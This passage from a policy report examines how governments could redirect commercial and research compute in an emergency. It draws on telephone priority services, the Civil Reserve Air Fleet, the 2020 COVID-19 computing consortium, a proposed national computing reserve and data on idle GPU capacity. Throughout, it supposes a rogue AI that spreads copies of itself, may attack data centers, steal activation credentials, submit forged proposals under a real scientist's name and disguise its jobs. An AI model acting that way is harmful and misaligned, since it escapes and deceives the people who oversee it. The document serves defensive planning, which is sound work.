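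European governments are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign providers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to restrict non-EU providers from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive workloads. If this puts more European compute under local operators, European governments will be able to direct that compute more easily, but US parent companies will no longer be able to offer it to a common pool.

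## Capacity promised in advance: telephone priority and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet

A government can arrange before a crisis to use private capacity during it. The owner uses the capacity commercially until an event named in a contract or regulation occurs, and then has to give the government priority. In a crisis, officials only have to decide that the event has occurred, whereas with a rated order they would still have most of the work to do. The United States has had such arrangements for telephone lines and aircraft for decades.

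### How telephone priority works

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs three priority telecommunications services, described in its *Priority Telecommunications Services*. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) gives priority to landline calls, the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) to mobile calls, and Telecommunications Service Priority to the repair and installation of critical lines. Government officials, emergency responders and companies that maintain critical infrastructure can enroll. The security staff of a large cloud company could probably qualify.

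A GETS user carries a card with a PIN. From any phone, the user dials an access number, then enters the PIN and the number to call. The phone companies' equipment marks the call as an emergency call. If every line on the route is busy, the call waits for the next free one ahead of ordinary calls, or takes a different route. GETS does not cut off calls in progress, according to CISA's *GETS Fact Sheet* (2019).

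A mobile call also needs a radio channel, which a GETS PIN cannot secure. The government added the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when congestion blocked many mobile calls. The user dials *272 before the number, and the network puts the call ahead of others waiting for a channel. WPS has five priority levels, with national leaders at the top and disaster recovery staff at the bottom. Some carriers go further, such as T-Mobile, whose *Wireless Priority Service* offers registered agencies preemption, which means the network can remove ordinary traffic to make room for theirs.

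FirstNet, the public safety network that AT&T runs under a federal contract, also uses preemption. The network recognizes the devices of police, fire and ambulance crews, so they do not have to dial a code. When a cell is full, the network can push ordinary users off to make room for these crews, but it does not interrupt 911 calls.

Telecommunications Service Priority applies to lines instead of calls. An organization registers a voice or data line in advance and receives a priority code. After a disaster, the phone company must repair lines with a code before lines without one. Defenders could register the data lines to the sites they expected to use. This would partly help if a rated order for accelerators does not also cover network links, which is unclear.

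### How well it works

The GETS fact sheet reports that more than 95% of GETS calls have gone through during emergencies. The figure for WPS is more than 93%, according to CISA's *WPS Fact Sheet* (2019). Both are averages over many incidents, so the rate in a single disaster could have been much lower.

Priority doesn't help when the network itself has stopped working. Verizon's *Voice Priority* promises WPS users a better chance of getting a call through only on "an operational cellular network". Hurricane Katrina put more than a thousand cell sites out of service in 2005, and dialing a priority code could not have connected a call through them. Users also forget how the services work. A guide from LMHPCO (2023), an association of hospices in Louisiana and Mississippi, relays Homeland Security's request that subscribers make practice calls before hurricane season.

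Subscribers pay nothing to use the services, and the phone companies bill GETS calls to the agency, according to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service* (2023). Ordinary callers receive no compensation when they have to wait.

### What airlines promise

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, is a group of commercial aircraft that US airlines have agreed to make available to the military. To join its international part, an airline must commit at least 40% of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15% of its suitable cargo aircraft, with four complete crews for each aircraft, according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The aircraft fly ordinary commercial routes until the military calls them up.

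In return, the airlines get access to the military's peacetime business. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024) reports that the fleet's 27 airlines carry more than 90% of the military's passengers and 40% of its cargo. The government pays other transport companies directly for being ready. For example, the Maritime Security Program pays shipping companies to maintain vessels for wartime use, according to Breaking Defense's *How private capital and allied investment can refill America's empty shelves* (2025).

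The military checks the airlines before it needs them. An airline must have provided comparable commercial service for a year, and pilots and maintenance experts from the Defense Department inspect its aircraft, training and records. The department then reviews its performance every six months.

The fleet has three stages. Stage I is for small regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war, and Stage III for national mobilization. The head of US Transportation Command can activate any of them with the Defense Secretary's approval. An airline has 24 to 48 hours after receiving a mission to have an aircraft ready, depending on the stage. Another Air Force fact sheet, the 521st Air Mobility Operations Wing's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, gives 24, 48 or 72 hours. Airlines use their own crews and mechanics to fly and maintain the aircraft, so the government does not have to learn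 how to run an airline.

### The three activations

The first activation of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet began on 17 August 1990, 15 days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It reached Stage II and lasted until 24 May 1991. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990* reports 5,460 missions, or about 20 a day, which carried 726,000 passengers and 230,000 tons of cargo. They cost $1.4 billion, or roughly $256,000 per mission.

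In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the government told 22 airlines to make 78 aircraft available, 47 for passengers and 31 for cargo, according to StrategyPage's *Air Transportation* (2003). The government may not have used all of them.

The third activation, for the evacuation of Afghanistan, was much smaller. In an announcement quoted in BizPac Review's *Delta, United, other commercial airlines ordered by Pentagon to transport Afghan evacuees* (2021), the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft, about 4% of the fleet. The aircraft did not fly into Kabul. Polek's *U.S. Airliners Activated for Afghanistan Airlift* (2021) reported that United's four, for example, flew to and from staging points outside the country.

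The Defense Secretary ordered that activation on 22 August 2021, a week after the Taliban entered Kabul. In both 1990 and 2021, officials took longer to decide than the airlines were given to respond. A contract can shorten the response time but has little effect on the time officials take to decide, unless it names a trigger they can recognize quickly.

Transportation Command tries to avoid activating the fleet. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the command gave the airlines a classified briefing and asked for volunteers. Five companies volunteered and have continued flying since, typically landing five or six freighters a day in Poland. David Atkinson, who manages the program, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the command wants to avoid needlessly harming the airlines' business, because the program depends on airlines choosing to stay in it. The power to order an activation probably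 makes volunteering more attractive, since an airline that volunteers has more say over which aircraft it provides.

Airlines buy their aircraft for commercial reasons, so the military cannot be sure of getting the types it needs. More freighters are coming onto the market, but many are passenger planes converted to carry light parcels, and they may lack the strong floors and large doors that military cargo requires. A compute reserve would have the same weakness if cloud companies bought chips or networks that suited their customers but not the defensive software.

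### Phone calls, aircraft and computations

Telephone priority rarely needs preemption because calls are short. If a mobile cell carries 60 calls and each lasts three minutes, a channel becomes free every three seconds on average. An official at the front of the queue usually waits only a few seconds, and no existing call has to be cut off.

A training cluster frees up far more slowly. Suppose it has 100,000 accelerators, all running ten-day jobs whose end dates are evenly spread. It would free 10,000 a day, so a defender who needs 50,000 would wait five days even at the front of the queue. The rogue AI in the earlier example would have overtaken the defenders by then. Defenders would need the right to stop training jobs, just as FirstNet can remove ordinary users.

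Chatbot requests are more like phone calls. Most finish within seconds or minutes, so an operator could stop sending new requests to some machines and let the current requests finish. Defenders might get inference machines this way by queuing, without cutting off any requests, although some agents work on a task for hours.

The bigger difference is how long defenders would keep the machines. A caller who gets a busy signal can try again in a few minutes, but a company that loses its accelerators to a search for software flaws could be without them for weeks. The company would have a much better claim to compensation. Telephone priority also works partly because few people have it. The 375,000 GETS users reported in 2019 were a tiny share of phone users, whereas defenders might want a large part of a single company's fleet. Taking the toy mobilization's 200,000 H100e from OpenAI alone would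 remove more than a tenth of its capacity, while taking them evenly from the five largest hyperscalers would use about 1.4% of what those companies owned at the end of 2025.

The air fleet is a better model for this because the equipment is large and expensive, the government may need it for months, and the owner's staff keep running it. A response time of 24 to 48 hours might be fast enough, since after two days the rogue AI in the earlier example has 0.4 units of compute and the defenders can apply one unit. If officials took a week to decide, as they did in 2021, the response would be too slow.

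The military can keep Civil Reserve Air Fleet planes away from the fighting, but defenders could not do the same for a data center. A site that joined the defense would give the rogue AI a reason to attack it, and an attack might also put the data of uninvolved tenants at risk. The government can insure the fleet's aircraft against war damage when commercial insurers will not. Cloud companies would probably want similar coverage before they signed an agreement to provide compute.

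### What a cloud version would need

The scheme would need a reliable way to tell who is entitled to use it. Stealing the compute equivalent of a GETS PIN could give someone control of 50,000 accelerators, rather than just priority on the phone network, so the rogue AI would have a strong reason to try. The cloud company should therefore require two officials to approve an activation, each with a physical security key, and then confirm it by calling a number agreed in advance. It should not accept a familiar voice as proof of identity, since AI can imitate voices. Each official would also need several deputies, because otherwise an activation could fail if one person was asleep.

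The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, would need priority levels. Defensive work should not automatically outrank everything else, because a hospital's system might matter more than a general search for software flaws, and the defenders might depend on a laboratory's model running in the same data center. One possible order, from highest priority to lowest, is tracing active copies of the rogue AI, essential services, the search for flaws, ordinary customers, and training and experiments. The scheduler would take machines from the lowest-priority work first.

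Tenants would have to know about all this when they signed. Their contracts could mark some accelerators as recallable and state how much warning tenants would get, how long the government could keep the machines and what tenants would be paid. This clause would also protect the cloud company from lawsuits even without a rated order. Existing long-term contracts probably lack such a clause, and tenants would be slow to accept one mid-contract. But the world's stock of AI compute is growing so fast that clauses in new contracts alone could soon cover a large amount.

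Tenants could receive a discount at all times and a payment during an emergency. If one H100e rents for $2 an hour and tenants accept a 5% discount for recallable machines, a reserve of 200,000 H100e would cost about $175 million a year in discounts. Using all of it for 30 days would cost another $288 million at the normal price. Some tenants would want far more, because an interrupted product launch can cost a company much more than the rent.

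The government could also copy the air fleet model and give its peacetime cloud business only to companies that pledge accelerators. Airlines pledge 15% of their cargo aircraft. If the five largest hyperscalers had pledged the same share of their AI compute, the reserve would have held about 2.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The incentive would be weaker than it is for airlines, because hyperscalers have plenty of commercial demand and Meta does not sell general cloud services to the government.

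A one-hour drill with 200,000 H100e would cost $400,000 in rent at the same price, plus whatever the interruption cost the tenants. It should run from the first phone call to the first useful result, because a drill that only transferred the machines would miss problems with credentials or software. The airlines get much of their practice from ordinary military flights, and defenders could get theirs by using a few of the pledged accelerators every day to look for software flaws.

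Cloud companies already have many of the parts.

| Requirement | What large cloud companies already have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated users | Security keys and approval by more than one person | An agreed list of defenders |
| Priority levels | Schedulers that rank jobs and can stop them | A level for outside defenders |
| Warnings to tenants | Interruptible rentals and clauses on suspending service | A clause for this kind of emergency |
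| Compensation | Discounts for interruptible machines, credits for outages | Payment for weeks without service |
| Drills | Regular tests of failures and recovery | Joint tests with the government |

No public contract seems to combine them for use against a rogue AI. A company could set up most of the technical parts itself, but it could not decide which officials have the right to activate the scheme.

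### Proposals for a compute reserve

A 2021 White House plan for a national computing reserve compared it to the air fleet, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. More recent proposals are about war. In April 2026, Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major at Georgetown University, argued in *The Hill* for contracts that would treat commercial AI data centers much like the air fleet. CSET's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* quotes her claim that faster access to commercial chips could let the military retrain a critical model in days instead of weeks.

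The main obstacle to Carroll's proposal is secrecy. Classified work has to run in dedicated facilities under government control, while commercial data centers may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. She would let classified work run in commercial data centers during defined emergencies, with software keeping it separate from everything else, though she concedes that such software is not foolproof. Relying on it would be riskier against a rogue AI that is good at hacking than against most human spies. But much of the defensive work would not be classified, since the code of many widely used programs is already public.

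The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), a US policy organization, wants a "Strategic Compute Reserve" in commercial data centers that the Pentagon has secured and certified in peacetime. This would take more preparation than Carroll's plan, but defenders would not have to rely on software alone. SCSP says that in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces' use of the Maven targeting system peaked at 20 billion tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.

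Processing 20 billion tokens takes relatively little compute. If a typical chatbot response takes 100 trillion calculations and contains about 500 tokens, the total would be about 4 × 10^21 calculations. About 23 H100s could do that in a day at their rated speed, or 230 at a tenth of that speed. SCSP expects a war with China to need far more compute than the Pentagon now plans for, and retraining models would add to the total. The Iran figures alone do not justify a reserve of hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but a search for flaws in much of the world's software might.

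Neither proposal is designed for a rogue AI, and adapting one would require more than rewording its trigger. Homeland Security might lead the response instead of the Pentagon, and the companies pledging chips might themselves be under attack. If the Pentagon had already reserved the same accelerators for a war, someone would also have to decide which emergency took priority.

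## The 2020 computing mobilization and the proposed national reserve

The 2021 plan modeled on the air fleet grew out of the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. Through the consortium, government laboratories, universities and technology companies began giving researchers free time on their supercomputers in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through the United States. The consortium is probably the closest precedent for redirecting large amounts of compute in an emergency, but its members took part voluntarily, and many already ran work for outside scientists.

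### Fifteen days to the first project

IBM and other supercomputing organizations acted separately until 11 March, when they began to discuss a joint effort. The National Science Foundation, for example, had opened its machines to COVID-19 researchers on 5 March, and Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits. On 17 March, IBM's head of research proposed a consortium to the White House.

The organizers received and judged applications through XSEDE, a project that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year for time on academic supercomputers. XSEDE's staff had adapted their system by 22 March, when President Trump announced the Consortium. The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started on 26 March, according to *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), a history by several of the organizers.

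The members agreed to a simple statement that they would provide computing and expertise at no cost, at their own risk and without liability to each other. They signed no formal legal agreements. A cloud company that interrupted paying tenants could not rely on a statement like this, because the tenants would not have agreed to it.

### From proposal to running job

A research team first submitted a proposal through XSEDE's system, describing the likely benefit, the method, the team's experience with supercomputers and the computing time it needed. Scientific reviewers then decided whether the project had merit. If they recommended it, a second committee, of people from the organizations providing the machines, matched it with a suitable computer. The team could ask for a particular machine, which helped if its software already ran there.

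The last step was to get an account at the chosen site, the only step that required a signed agreement. The sites gave these requests priority and typically finished in a day or two, though the organizers had expected this step to be slow.

The Consortium does not seem to have published how long proposals usually waited before their jobs ran, but its milestones allow a rough estimate. The Department of Energy counted 50 proposals by 15 April, 100 by 9 May and 50 active projects on 15 May. In the longer run, a little over half of all proposals became projects, so 50 projects would have required about 90 proposals, which the Consortium had received by around 4 May. If few projects had already finished by 15 May, the typical wait was probably between one and two weeks.

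At first the Consortium had plenty of machines and few projects. ExecutiveGov's *COVID-19 Supercomputer Consortium Eyes Public Access to Research Data* reported that the Consortium had begun to supply more than 402 petaflops (402 quadrillion calculations a second) for 15 proposals. The share of available compute doing useful work, q(t) in the earlier formula, may have limited the early effort more than the number of machines did.

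### 600 petaflops and one AI cluster

The Consortium started with over 300 petaflops. By November 2020 it had 43 members and 600 petaflops, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020). By October 2021, reviewers had considered more than 180 proposals, and over 100 projects were running or complete.

The 600 petaflops were mostly nominal compute. At the launch, researchers had access only to "portions of" 16 systems, according to Route Fifty's *HPC resources for COVID-19 research* (2020). The consortium's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit at its full 200 petaflops, although Summit also had other work. It lists Japan's Fugaku, which was not yet fully in service, at about 89 of its eventual 537 petaflops. There seems to be no public count of how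 much computing the COVID-19 projects used.

Comparing the Consortium directly with an AI data center overstates the data center's advantage, because the two are usually measured at different levels of precision. Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, can perform roughly 590,000 quadrillion operations a second, almost a thousand times the Consortium's final total of 603 petaflops. H100e measure 8-bit operations, which are precise enough for many AI models, while supercomputer operators usually quote 64-bit speeds, because many scientific simulations need the extra precision. A chip can do far more 8-bit operations than 64-bit ones in the same time.

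According to its specifications, Fugaku is eight times faster at 8 bits than at 64. If the same ratio held for the Consortium's other machines, the whole Consortium would equal about 2,400 H100e, and Colossus 1 would have about 120 times its capacity. This correction for precision is rough because the machines had very different chips. Even so, the largest research mobilization of 2020 probably had only about 1% of the compute that defenders apply in the toy mobilization.

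### Folding@home

Another effort, the volunteer project Folding@home, relied on home computers to simulate how proteins move. Its servers divide a large simulation into small tasks and send them to volunteers' computers, which return the results and receive new tasks.

*SARS-CoV-2 simulations go exascale* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) describes growth from about 30,000 active devices before the pandemic to more than a million. It conservatively estimates the peak speed at 1.01 exaflops (1,010 petaflops), with some 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million processor cores running. That exceeds the Consortium's total, but the two figures are not directly comparable because home graphics cards do most of this work at lower precision.

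In March 2020, volunteers joined faster than the project's servers could hand out tasks. Many computers sat idle until the project added servers and its scientists prepared more simulations. A defensive effort could have the same problem if it received a hundred thousand accelerators before anyone had divided the work of checking software into tasks.

The simulations covered a total of a tenth of a second of the viral proteins' motion, an enormous amount for this kind of work. They predicted that the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, opens much further than experiments had shown. They also revealed more than 50 "cryptic" pockets, which are places where a drug might attach but which are hidden in ordinary images of the proteins. These were leads for drug designers, who still had to make and test the drugs.

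### What the organizers learned

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) is a White House plan for a permanent successor to the Consortium. Its main lesson from 2020 is that researchers needed software, data and experts as well as advanced computers, and that giving them access took a great deal of work.

The Consortium was quick to recruit owners of computers, but the Council thought the project would have achieved more, especially in patient care and epidemiology, if it had involved the main health agencies and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) earlier. Defenders could make the same mistake by signing up cloud companies but not the companies and agencies that would have to install the software repairs.

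Moving machines to COVID-19 research delayed other science. The Council warned that this might harm the country's long-term competitiveness, though it did not estimate how large the harm would be. The Consortium's staff also had to take on the extra work at short notice.

Because the Consortium had no formal agreements and mixed public and private machines, it accepted only open, publishable work, which excluded some drug companies' projects. The Council concluded that an arrangement limited to fundamental research was inadequate for cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure, both of which would be central to fighting a rogue AI.

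### A virus and an adversary

The Consortium is good evidence that owners can agree to share machines within days when the danger is obvious and an application system already exists. It accepted new requests until May 2022, so voluntary support can also last. It is weaker evidence about commercial compute. The public laboratories exist to do research, so COVID-19 projects suited their purpose. The cloud companies also contributed, but there seems to be no public record of how much capacity, if any, they took from paying customers.

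Fifteen days would be far too slow against the rogue AI in the earlier example, which overtakes the defenders on the fourth day. If a reserve with its own application system already existed, defenders could skip most of that time. They would be in time if they waited only two days, as the first COVID-19 project did, but not if they waited a week or more, as most of the projects probably did. They could avoid the longer wait by approving people and projects before a crisis.

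A rogue AI could itself apply to the reserve for computer time. Reviewers in 2020 looked for a plausible project and an experienced team, and a capable model might write a convincing proposal under a real scientist's name. The reserve would therefore need to check identities as strictly as the activation scheme for cloud companies described earlier. Open publication would also be risky, because the rogue AI could disguise its copies better if defenders published how they tell them from ordinary jobs.

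Home computers would be even harder to protect. Some might already be infected, and any owner could read or falsify the work. Folding@home's method could still suit searching public code for flaws, which also divides into independent tasks. But most home graphics cards lack the memory for a large model, and an infected computer could pass any flaw it found to the rogue AI before anyone fixed it.

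### The blueprint for a standing reserve

The Council's plan would turn the improvised Consortium into a permanent organization. Government agencies, universities, nonprofits and companies would join as providers of computers, software, data or expertise. A Program Office would sign agreements with them, maintain the application system and run at least one exercise a year.

The Program Office would also write the criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve, and a separate federal body would approve each activation. The office could request activation for a crisis that met none of the criteria, so the plan would not have to mention a rogue AI. This is more flexible than a narrow trigger, but officials who had never considered a rogue AI might take longer to decide.

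The office would cost about $2 million a year, and the software for connecting the providers' machines another $2 million. That is very little compared with the $7.8 billion the federal government requested for computing and networking research and development in fiscal year 2026 (National Science and Technology Council, *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement*, 2026).

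The larger cost is extra capacity. Based on agencies' experience with similar schemes, the Council estimated that an agency needs 20% more capacity than usual to be ready for an emergency. Suppose an agency needs 10,000 accelerators and the reserve pays for 2,000 more. In normal times, the agency uses all 12,000. In an emergency, it has to release far more than the extra 2,000, perhaps 6,000. The money therefore buys extra research capacity in normal times as well as the right to use the machines in a crisis.

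Applying this to a frontier laboratory would be expensive, since a fifth of OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending would be about $10 billion. Under the recallable contracts discussed earlier, customers would pay for most of the capacity, so 200,000 H100e would cost about $175 million a year in discounts.

The plan has two weaknesses that would matter in a crisis involving a rogue AI. First, it describes users as planning to release their data and code to the public, even though the Council wanted the reserve to handle sensitive work. Second, it assumes that the providers' machines will be safe to use. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of seven respondents to the government's request for comments, warned that a crisis might itself disrupt the reserve's computers. The company also argued that providers should not be able to opt out when the reserve needed what they had promised.

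### The 2024 exercise

On 21 August 2024, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, brought together 20 experts to discuss how a reserve might work. Most came from federal agencies and national laboratories, a few came from universities, and no cloud company took part. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes two scenarios: a huge spill of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay, and an eruption of Mount Rainier, which participants considered one week and then six months after it began.

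For each scenario, the participants discussed which computers and data their agencies could offer, who might use them, how to rank requests, and which laws would allow the agencies to help. They did not move any jobs between machines.

They thought agencies could solve the technical problems of working together fairly quickly, but legal authority was a bigger obstacle. Even during a crisis, an agency might need months to get permission to join the reserve or share its resources with another agency, and might need a new law or a presidential order. Several participants said agencies might find it harder to reach agreements with each other than to connect their computers.

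This seems to conflict with 2020, when the members needed only a week and a statement of intent. The difference is probably partly that the computing centers in 2020 mostly gave computing time to outside researchers, as many of them already did, while the exercise also considered agencies using one another's machines and data. Participants pointed out that the Consortium had relied on volunteers in an extraordinary situation, so a permanent reserve might not get the same cooperation.

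The group did not settle which emergencies the reserve should respond to. Participants wanted it to respond to smaller crises than COVID-19 too, but FEMA was already dealing with more than a dozen emergencies, too many for the reserve to take on. They also left the reserve's leaders to decide whether it should only support research or also help run the emergency response. Against a rogue AI, it would have to help run the response. Studying how the AI had spread would be useful, but defenders would also need to search live networks for its copies.

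The exercise is only modest evidence about a rogue AI crisis. It involved a gas spill, which, unlike a rogue AI, cannot hide in the computers that scientists use to study it. No cloud companies attended, so the participants also could not establish whether a company would interrupt service to its customers. But the legal problem they identified would probably be at least as serious in a rogue AI crisis, when agencies might want to share classified information and secret lists of software flaws.

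### The reserve in late 2026

In March 2025, researchers, officials and staff from companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft met at a workshop on using computers to make decisions in emergencies. The *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025) recommends creating the reserve, setting up a body to coordinate it, and holding exercises about twice a year. It suggests using the exercises to check whether the right models and tools are in the right places, and whether a response would take 10 minutes or three months. These checks would test readiness much better than measuring the reserve's computing power in petaflops.

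The reserve has had a Pilot Program Office since at least 2024. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, describes the office on its web page as an effort to "envision a pathway" to rapid access to computers. Its members include the Defense and Energy Departments, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, but the page does not list Homeland Security, which might lead the response to a rogue AI. The most recent activity on the page is the March 2025 workshop. As of December 2026, the reserve still appears to be a plan with a small office, and there seems to be no public record of it acquiring machines, signing up providers or holding a live exercise since the workshop.

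In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), instead proposed "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centers, power and technical staff under government control. He compared it to the country's emergency oil reserve. OpenAI would probably benefit, since the government would need models to run on those chips, but his example is relevant to defense. Los Alamos National Laboratory already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado, so it could securely run OpenAI's o3 model once the model became available, without first having to find chips.

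In September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) announced a five-year, $35 million federal award to run an operations center for the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers access to AI computing. The center will support everyday research and is not an emergency reserve. However, XSEDE's existing staff and software for assigning computer time helped the Consortium open within days, and the new center could give defenders a similar head start if the government prepared it for sensitive work.

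## How much capacity in AI data centers is idle

Defenders would meet the least resistance if they could use idle accelerators. One survey puts average GPU use in companies at only 5%, which suggests that plenty are idle. Yet Microsoft says it can't add capacity fast enough to meet demand. Both can be true, because the survey measures how much companies use their GPUs, while Microsoft is describing how much capacity customers want.

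### Four measures of use

"Utilization" can mean at least four things: the share of an operator's chips allocated to customers, the share of time those chips are busy, the share of their peak arithmetic speed they reach while busy, and the share of installed power that a site draws.

Suppose a data center has 1,000 accelerators and has allocated 900 of them. Each allocated chip is busy 60% of the time, so 540 are busy on average. While busy, a chip achieves 40% of its peak speed, which is typical of well-run training of large models. The data center does as much arithmetic as 216 chips at full speed, or 21.6% of its peak. The operator can hand over only the 100 unallocated chips, or 10% of the total, without displacing anyone, even though about 78% of the data center's peak capacity is unused.

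Of the unused 78.4%, 10 percentage points come from unallocated chips, 36 from allocated chips waiting for work, and 32.4 from busy chips running below their peak. Nobody else can use those 32.4 points, because a chip waiting for data from its own memory is still occupied. The defenders' software would also lose speed waiting for memory. If the defenders kept the 100 unallocated chips constantly busy at 40% of peak, they would get 4% of the data center's peak arithmetic.

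Power draw is an even worse measure of how many chips are free. If a busy chip draws 80% of its maximum power and a waiting chip draws 20%, the chips in this example draw about 52% of their maximum. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) examines the power that GPUs use while they hold a job but do no work. A large site could draw its usual 60–80% of maximum power even with every chip rented out.

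| Measure | Value in the example | What it doesn't tell defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated | 90% | Whether customers are using them |
| Time that allocated chips are busy | 60% | Whether the customer would give up the idle time |
| Peak arithmetic achieved while busy | 40% | Whether another job would fit on the chip |
| Installed power drawn | 52% | Who has the chips |

Even allocation figures can be misleading, because an operator may promise the same chip to several customers who rarely need it at once. *FlexPipe* (2025) found that customers' claims on GPUs at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, averaged 216% of the GPUs available.

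A GPU can look busy for reasons that have little to do with useful work, warns *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), which uses four language models to compare eight ways of measuring how hard a GPU is working. For its TPUs, Google measures three things separately rather than relying on one percentage, according to *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025): whether jobs get the chips they need, whether they make progress once they have them, and how efficiently the program uses them. For training, Google counts only the time when all of a job's chips are available at once, since a job that needs 1,000 chips may be unable to do anything with 999.

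### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence covers 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba over six months of 2025. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) found that jobs with guaranteed access held 68% of the GPUs on average. Cheaper "spot" jobs, which Alibaba can stop when a guaranteed job needs the chips, raised the total to 93%. For the H800, one of the more powerful Nvidia chips in the fleet, guaranteed jobs held 55% and all jobs held 87%.

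At an average moment, about 7% of the GPUs, or 11,000, were not allocated to any job. Another 25% were allocated to jobs whose owners had accepted the risk of interruption. *Kant* (2025) reports the same total allocation, about 93%, in an inference cluster of around a hundred GPUs.

Alibaba's chips were far less busy than these allocation figures suggest. For jobs that served users directly, the median use of the GPU's arithmetic units was only 6%. The generative models among these jobs used 5% of the arithmetic units but filled 94% of the GPU's memory. These models spend much of their time reading from memory, which leaves the arithmetic units idle. On an Nvidia H20, which has 96 gigabytes of memory, such a model would leave less than 6 gigabytes free. That is too little for another large model, so defenders would have to remove the customer's model before they could use the idle arithmetic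 units.

Software can use some of the idle time between users' requests. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent, another Chinese technology company, that runs batch jobs on inference GPUs whenever the main model is idle. Across about 8,050 GPUs, batch jobs ran 34.6% of the time and did as much work as 2,170 dedicated GPUs, or 27% of the fleet. In tests, users waited less than 5% longer for a response to begin. Tencent ran real jobs this way for more than three months, which is strong evidence that the idle time is usable.

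Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, estimated that it could lend out 38% of the time on 1,100 GPUs that served less popular models if a sleeping model could wake in five seconds (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *ModelLess*). If waking took four minutes, the share fell to 8%, because returning users would have to wait too long. Even the 38% is an upper bound, partly because it assumes there is always enough other work to fill the gaps. The study also covered services that had little traffic on the day they were selected, so a popular chatbot would probably have much less idle time.

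A job can also hold a chip without ever starting. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) analyzed 40 million job records from Alibaba and found that 52.7% of the jobs never became ready to run, even though their machines had enough GPUs. The share of GPU time wasted could be lower, because many of the failed jobs may have been short. About 92% of training jobs became ready, compared with 42% of batch inference jobs. Defenders would often run batch inference, so some of their jobs would probably fail after receiving chips.

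### The low figures, and the older ones

The 5% figure comes from Cast AI, a company that sells software for reducing cloud costs. Zhang and Liao report that it is the average GPU utilization in a survey of more than 23,000 clusters that use Kubernetes, a common program for running software across many machines. The survey covers ordinary companies' clusters, and one of the main problems it found is GPUs that companies have allocated but hardly use. Cast AI has a commercial reason to draw attention to this waste, though that doesn't make the figure wrong. But the figure is very weak evidence about the giant sites that hold much of the world's AI compute. If the average gives every cluster equal weight, a cluster with eight mostly idle GPUs counts as much as one with 8,000 busy ones.

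Universities can have low utilization too. *DeepShare* (2026) monitored 219 GPUs at one university for a week and found that they used 19.8% of their computing capacity on average. Jobs were still waiting in line, because a research group that had used its fixed quota could not use another group's idle GPUs.

A 2025 review cited by Zhang and Liao puts typical utilization at Alibaba, Microsoft, the Chinese AI company SenseTime and others at 25–50%. Much of the evidence for figures like these predates today's large language models. For example, *MLaaS in the Wild*, by Weng, Xiao and colleagues, studied over 6,000 Alibaba GPUs in 2020, when the median job requested one GPU. By 2025, the median generative AI job at Alibaba requested four.

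Clusters of the same period could also differ greatly in how much GPU memory they used. *Harvest* (2026) collects earlier measurements, including an average of 42% at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In Kalos, a cluster that Shanghai AI Laboratory used to develop language models, half of the GPUs were using more than 75% of their memory. Defenders would have found much more room in memory for a second model at ByteDance.

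None of these measurements covers frontier training runs. Li and colleagues exclude these runs because they usually take place on separate clusters. There seems to be no public record of how busy OpenAI's or Anthropic's chips are. Alibaba's smaller training jobs kept their GPUs about as busy at night as during the day, so a cluster probably has little idle time during a frontier training run.

### Where idle capacity comes from

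| Source | How long it lasts | Could an outsider use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand at night | Several hours | Yes, if the work can stop by morning |
| Gaps between requests | Seconds to hours | Only through the operator's own software |
| Unused reservations | Hours to months | With the customer's consent |
| Fragments of servers | Until neighboring jobs end | Yes, for small models |
| Spares for failures | Until a chip fails | Yes, but the operator may need them back at once |
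| Chips awaiting installation or power | Weeks to months | No |

Alibaba gives customers a rebate for releasing reserved GPUs that they do not need for a few hours. The amount released peaks around midnight at up to 10,000 GPU hours, which is about 6% of the fleet if that is the total for a single hour. Spot jobs already use 90% of the released time, so little of it is idle. Less would be available if a rogue AI attacked at midday, when customers need their chips.

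The idle gaps at Ant Group were mostly short, with a median of 62 seconds when the operator lent out GPUs after a minute without requests. But gaps of more than an hour, though few, made up 59% of the idle time. A defender who searched code in small pieces could use both short and long gaps. One who needed ten minutes to load a model would have to wait for the long gaps, and users would still reclaim a typical GPU about 99 times a day.

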